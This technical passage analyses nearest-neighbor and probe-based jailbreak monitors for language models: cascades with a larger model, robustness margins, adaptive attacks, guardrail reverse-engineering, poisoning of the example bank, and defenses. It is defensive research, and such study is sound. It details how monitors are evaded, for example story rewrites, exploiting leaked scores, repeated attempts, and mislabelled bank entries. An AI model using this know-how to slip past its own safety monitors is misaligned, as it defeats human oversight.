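Sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either detector alone. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade could beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. If every input cost the same, sending 8% to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, so the cascade that costs one fiftieth must send fewer inputs or mostly short ones. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Cascades with Flash did better than those with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level.

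### A nearest-neighbor first stage

Both cascades used trained probes on activations that the main model had already computed. A nearest-neighbor monitor with a small bank would need almost as little extra computation if it could use the same activations, but the cascade saves less if the monitor needs a separate forward pass. If kNNGuard runs first and sends 8% of prompts to the safety guard from its benchmark, the average time is 47 + 0.08 × 455, or about 83 milliseconds, and kNNGuard accounts for more than half of it. A prompt that needs both checks takes about 500 milliseconds.

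The monitor also needs a rule for deciding which inputs are uncertain. Because a vote ignores how far away the neighbors are, the builder should send an input to the larger model if its vote is between the two thresholds or its nearest neighbors are beyond a set distance. If 5% of harmless inputs have votes between the thresholds and 3% exceed the distance limit, at most 8% of harmless inputs go to the larger model.

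That share can rise quickly when traffic changes. If the second-stage classifier costs 25% as much to run as the main model, sending it 8% of inputs adds 2% to the computing bill. If a new group of users raises the share to 40%, the addition rises to 10%, and the second stage needs five times its usual capacity. The operator should plan for this, since clearing the extra inputs would leave the least familiar ones without a second check.

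## Testing against deliberate evasion

Most jailbreak collections contain prompts written to get past a model's refusal training, not a nearest-neighbor monitor. A monitor's recall on them therefore doesn't predict its recall on adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the monitor as well as the model's refusals. If a monitor misses 5% of a fixed set of attacks, an attacker who can find out which phrasings it misses will send only those, and the monitor will miss nearly everything they send.

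### What the attacker knows and can change

| Attacker | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the monitor | The model's answers | The prompt |
| Able to query the monitor | Also which requests it blocks, and perhaps their scores | The prompt |
| Fully informed | Also the model's weights, the bank, the scoring formula and the threshold | The prompt |
| Able to write to the bank | Some or all of the above | Also the stored examples |

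*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) tests a detector based on Mahalanobis distance against a fully informed attacker, who knows the mean, covariance, layers, token positions and threshold but can't change the model's weights or the calibration data. The same assumption is sensible for nearest-neighbor monitors. Azov and colleagues took SALLIE's harmful examples from public attack benchmarks and used models with published weights, so an outsider could know much of the bank without a leak.

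An attack should count as successful only if the monitor doesn't flag it and the model gives a harmful answer, because rewriting a request until it looks harmless may also remove what made it harmful. Kramár and colleagues count an attack only if the answer is at least as harmful as the one a Gemini model without safety training gives to the original request.

### A guarantee for one nearest neighbor

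A nearest-neighbor monitor does offer an exact guarantee, though only in activation space. Take k = 1. Let the nearest harmful example lie at Euclidean distance a from an input's activation and the nearest harmless one at distance b, with a < b, so that the monitor flags the input. Now shift the activation by a distance ε. By the triangle inequality, the nearest harmful example is at most a + ε away, and no harmless example is closer than b − ε. The label therefore stays the same as long as

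a + ε < b − ε, which means ε < (b − a)/2

In the example used earlier to compare scoring formulas, a = 0.632 and b = 0.707, so the margin is 0.0375. The activations there have length 1, so any shift that changes the label must rotate the activation by at least about two degrees. The calculation needs Euclidean distances because cosine distance doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

The argument extends to larger k. With k = 3, the monitor flags an input exactly when the second-nearest harmful example is closer than the second-nearest harmless one. Those distances were 0.894 and 1.000, so the margin was 0.053.

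Adding matched negatives to cut false alarms reduces the guaranteed margin. If an attack and its clean twin lie a distance v apart in the bank, even an exact copy of the attack has a margin of at most v/2 with k = 1.

### Why the margin doesn't limit changes to the prompt

The margin limits how far the activation can move, but an attacker changes the prompt, so a builder would also need a bound on how far a given change to the prompt can move the activation. Papernot and McDaniel explain that each layer of a network can magnify small changes in its input. If each of 16 layers could increase a difference by half, together they could multiply it by 1.5¹⁶, or about 660, and a margin of 0.0375 would shrink to about 0.00006 at the input. Text has no changes that small, since replacing a single token swaps one whole vector for another.

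Even without an attacker, ordinary variation between inputs can change the distance by more than the margin. In Ronchetti's audit of kNNGuard, which tested the effect of input length, the average cosine distance to the 13 nearest examples rose from 0.706 to 0.869 on Qwen3.5-4B as inputs got longer. For unit vectors, this is a rise of about 0.13 in Euclidean distance, more than three times the margin in the example.

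An attacker can reword a whole text request, as long as the model still gives the harmful answer. Researchers who study attacks on images usually consider only changes small enough that a person still sees the same picture.

### How large k must be for robustness

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, define the robustness radius of a neighbor vote as the distance from an input to the closest point that gets the other label. They prove that for any fixed k, this radius shrinks to zero as the bank grows, wherever harmful and harmless inputs overlap.

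To see why, suppose that 90% of the inputs in some region are harmful. With k = 1, an input's nearest example there is harmful 90% of the time, so the monitor can be fairly accurate. But one in ten stored examples there is harmless, and as the bank gets denser, the nearest harmless one gets closer to any given input. With k = 3, the attacker needs a spot where two of the three nearest examples are harmless, and a dense enough bank has such a spot nearby too.

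A larger k can remove these pockets. For a bank of n examples in d dimensions, the proof shows that k of the order of √(d n log n) is enough for the vote's robustness to approach that of the best possible classifier. With so many neighbors, the harmful share is close to its expected value everywhere at once. The theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified. Setting it to 1 gives these values:

| Monitor | n | d | √(d n log n) | k used |
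|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 100 | 2,560 | 1,100 | 13 |
| SALLIE on Gemma-3, text | 65,000 | 64 | 6,800 | 3 |
| SALLIE on Gemma-3, images | 65,000 | 2,560 | 43,000 | 11 |

By this formula, kNNGuard would need more neighbors than it has examples. With 2,560 dimensions, a bank would need nearly 4 million examples for k to fall to a tenth of the bank's size.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that these values of k are sufficient but leave open whether they are necessary, although *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) describes the result as a lower bound on k. Activations may also vary in far fewer than 2,560 directions, in which case a smaller k could be enough. However, matching the best classifier helps only if that classifier is robust. The theorem also concerns shifts in activations, so it doesn't limit how far an attacker can change the prompt.

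Because this k is impractically large, they propose pruning the bank and using k = 1. Their algorithm keeps the examples whose surroundings clearly agree with their labels, then removes as few of the others as possible so that no harmful example lies within a distance r of a harmless one. An input very close to a stored example then has a margin of about r/2. On three datasets, this did about as well as an ordinary nearest-neighbor classifier or better. In a safety monitor, however, pruning would remove an attack or its clean twin whenever the two are closer than r, and those pairs are there to reduce false alarms.

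### The 2018 tests of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel ran both kinds of test on their image classifier. They began with three standard attacks that alter an image to fool the underlying network, without accounting for neighbors. The table shows the share of altered images that each system still classified correctly.

| Attack | Handwritten digits, network alone | Handwritten digits, with neighbors | House numbers, network alone | House numbers, with neighbors |
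|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 27.1% | 54.9% | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Many small steps | 0.7% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| Search for a minimal change | 0.7% | 94.4% | 4.7% | 80.5% |

Using nearest neighbors helped against all three attacks, but the many-step attack still caused errors on more than 80% of images. Most of the wrong answers had low credibility, so an operator could have caught many of them.

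The adaptive test assumed an attacker who knew the training data and targeted the first layer where the classifier looks up neighbors. This attack succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers. The researchers argue that it often had to change the image's meaning, since many of the successful images also looked ambiguous or wrong to people.

On digits, the adapted attack succeeded less often than the many-step attack, which caused errors on 83% of them even though it ignored the neighbors and made slightly smaller changes. The adapted attack was therefore probably a weak test, since an informed attacker can always use an older attack instead. Later evaluations, including *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), found the protection weaker than the 2018 results suggested.

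### Adaptive tests of current monitors

The best evidence from a deployed system concerns trained probes. Kramár and colleagues state that their improvements to Gemini's probes "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". In one test, a Gemini model rewrote requests for help with cyberattacks as parts of a story. The probe they selected for further experiments missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks and 42% of the rewritten requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the rewritten requests, and another probe missed only 4% but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

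They also told the attacking model after each attempt whether it had evaded the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. Over ten attempts, the attacker did no better with this feedback than by starting afresh each time. Repeated attempts could still be effective without feedback, because a single attempt succeeded 20% of the time, or 26% after an automated search improved the attacker's instructions. If every request had the same 20% chance, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 89% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder than others.

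Researchers have also evaded activation monitors by optimizing inputs to produce activations that look harmless. Kale and Vishwanath acknowledge this risk but didn't test it. *Activation Monitoring*, an earlier study of simple probes, found them more robust than text classifiers at every level of attacker access it considered, though they could still be easy to evade.

At least one recent nearest-neighbor monitor, MTK, has an adaptive test. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) defines three attacks adapted to MTK's harmful and harmless banks, including one that targets the neighbor pattern MTK scores. But an attacker may not need to adapt, because MTK misses most existing jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate.

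The main results for similar monitors don't involve an informed attacker. Azov and colleagues tested SALLIE on fixed collections. Hua and colleagues held out whole types of attack, which tests unfamiliar attacks rather than attacks adapted to the monitor. Abdelfattah and colleagues mention no adaptive test in their summary of kNNGuard.

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related filter called LADE. It uses the probabilities a model gives to 500 possible first tokens of its answer, and flags a request if they are close to those for known harmful requests. The paper uses five kinds of jailbreak, four optimized against particular models and one based on a fixed template. All five target the model's refusals, not LADE's distances. LADE's design may also make evasion easier, because its reference set contains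 only harmful requests and an input passes if it is far from all of them. With a vote between harmful and harmless examples, an attacker has to get harmless examples among the input's nearest neighbors.

### Controlling access to the bank and scores

Anyone with a copy of the bank and the model can test prompts without the operator seeing the attempts. The operator should therefore restrict access to the bank and include some private examples in it, so that public datasets don't reveal all of its contents.

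Attackers can also learn from the monitor's responses. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that outsiders with modest resources can closely approximate a guardrail's policy by querying it. Exact scores would make this easier, because they show whether a change to a prompt brought it closer to the threshold. Operators need the score and the neighbors, but users should see neither. The paper suggests watching for query patterns that look like attempts to learn the policy, withholding or blurring responses to suspicious queries, and changing the policy over time.

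The Gemini tests show that hiding responses isn't enough if attackers can keep trying. The operator also needs to limit repeated attempts and look for accounts that make them. Adding random noise to the monitor's decisions could even help an attacker. Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker can then resubmit a request until it passes.

### Checking new examples before they enter the bank

Write access is more dangerous than read access because it lets someone weaken a monitor like kNNGuard in seconds, without a training run that colleagues might notice. Users may also have indirect write access, for example if the operator adds every successful appeal against a false alarm as a harmless example. In a plain vote with k = 3, two mislabelled examples close to an attack are enough to let it through.

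The operator should record where each example came from, who labelled it and when it entered the bank. A second person should confirm the labels of examples that users supplied. Before adding a batch, the operator can score a fixed set of known attacks with and without the batch, and investigate any attack that the monitor no longer flags. The fixed set should cover many kinds of attack because, when the monitor standardizes activations, one extreme example can change distances throughout the bank. Keeping earlier versions of the bank makes it easy to undo a bad update.

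### An independent second check

A second check protects against evasion only if it can catch inputs that the monitor has cleared. In a cascade, an attack that the monitor confidently scores as harmless never reaches the larger model. kNNGuard's blend has a similar weakness because a confident embedding score can override the activation score. If the activation score is 0.85 and the embedding score is 0, the blended score is 0 and the input passes. Flagging an input when either score is high would force the attacker to evade both, but would cause more false alarms.

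*Activation Monitoring* found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, which is a good reason to combine them. If the same held for the rewritten cyberattack requests, about 9% of them (0.42 × 0.21) would get past both Gemini's selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But an attacker who can test prompts against both will search for ones that both miss, so this estimate doesn't apply to adaptive attacks.

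If running a second model on every request is too expensive, an operator can run it on a random sample of the requests the monitor clears. Suppose an LLM judge with 80% recall checks 1% of cleared requests. It has a 0.8% chance of catching any one harmful request that was cleared, but an 80% chance of catching at least one of 200. Random checks will rarely stop an attacker who needs a single answer, but they can reveal an evasion method that people use repeatedly.
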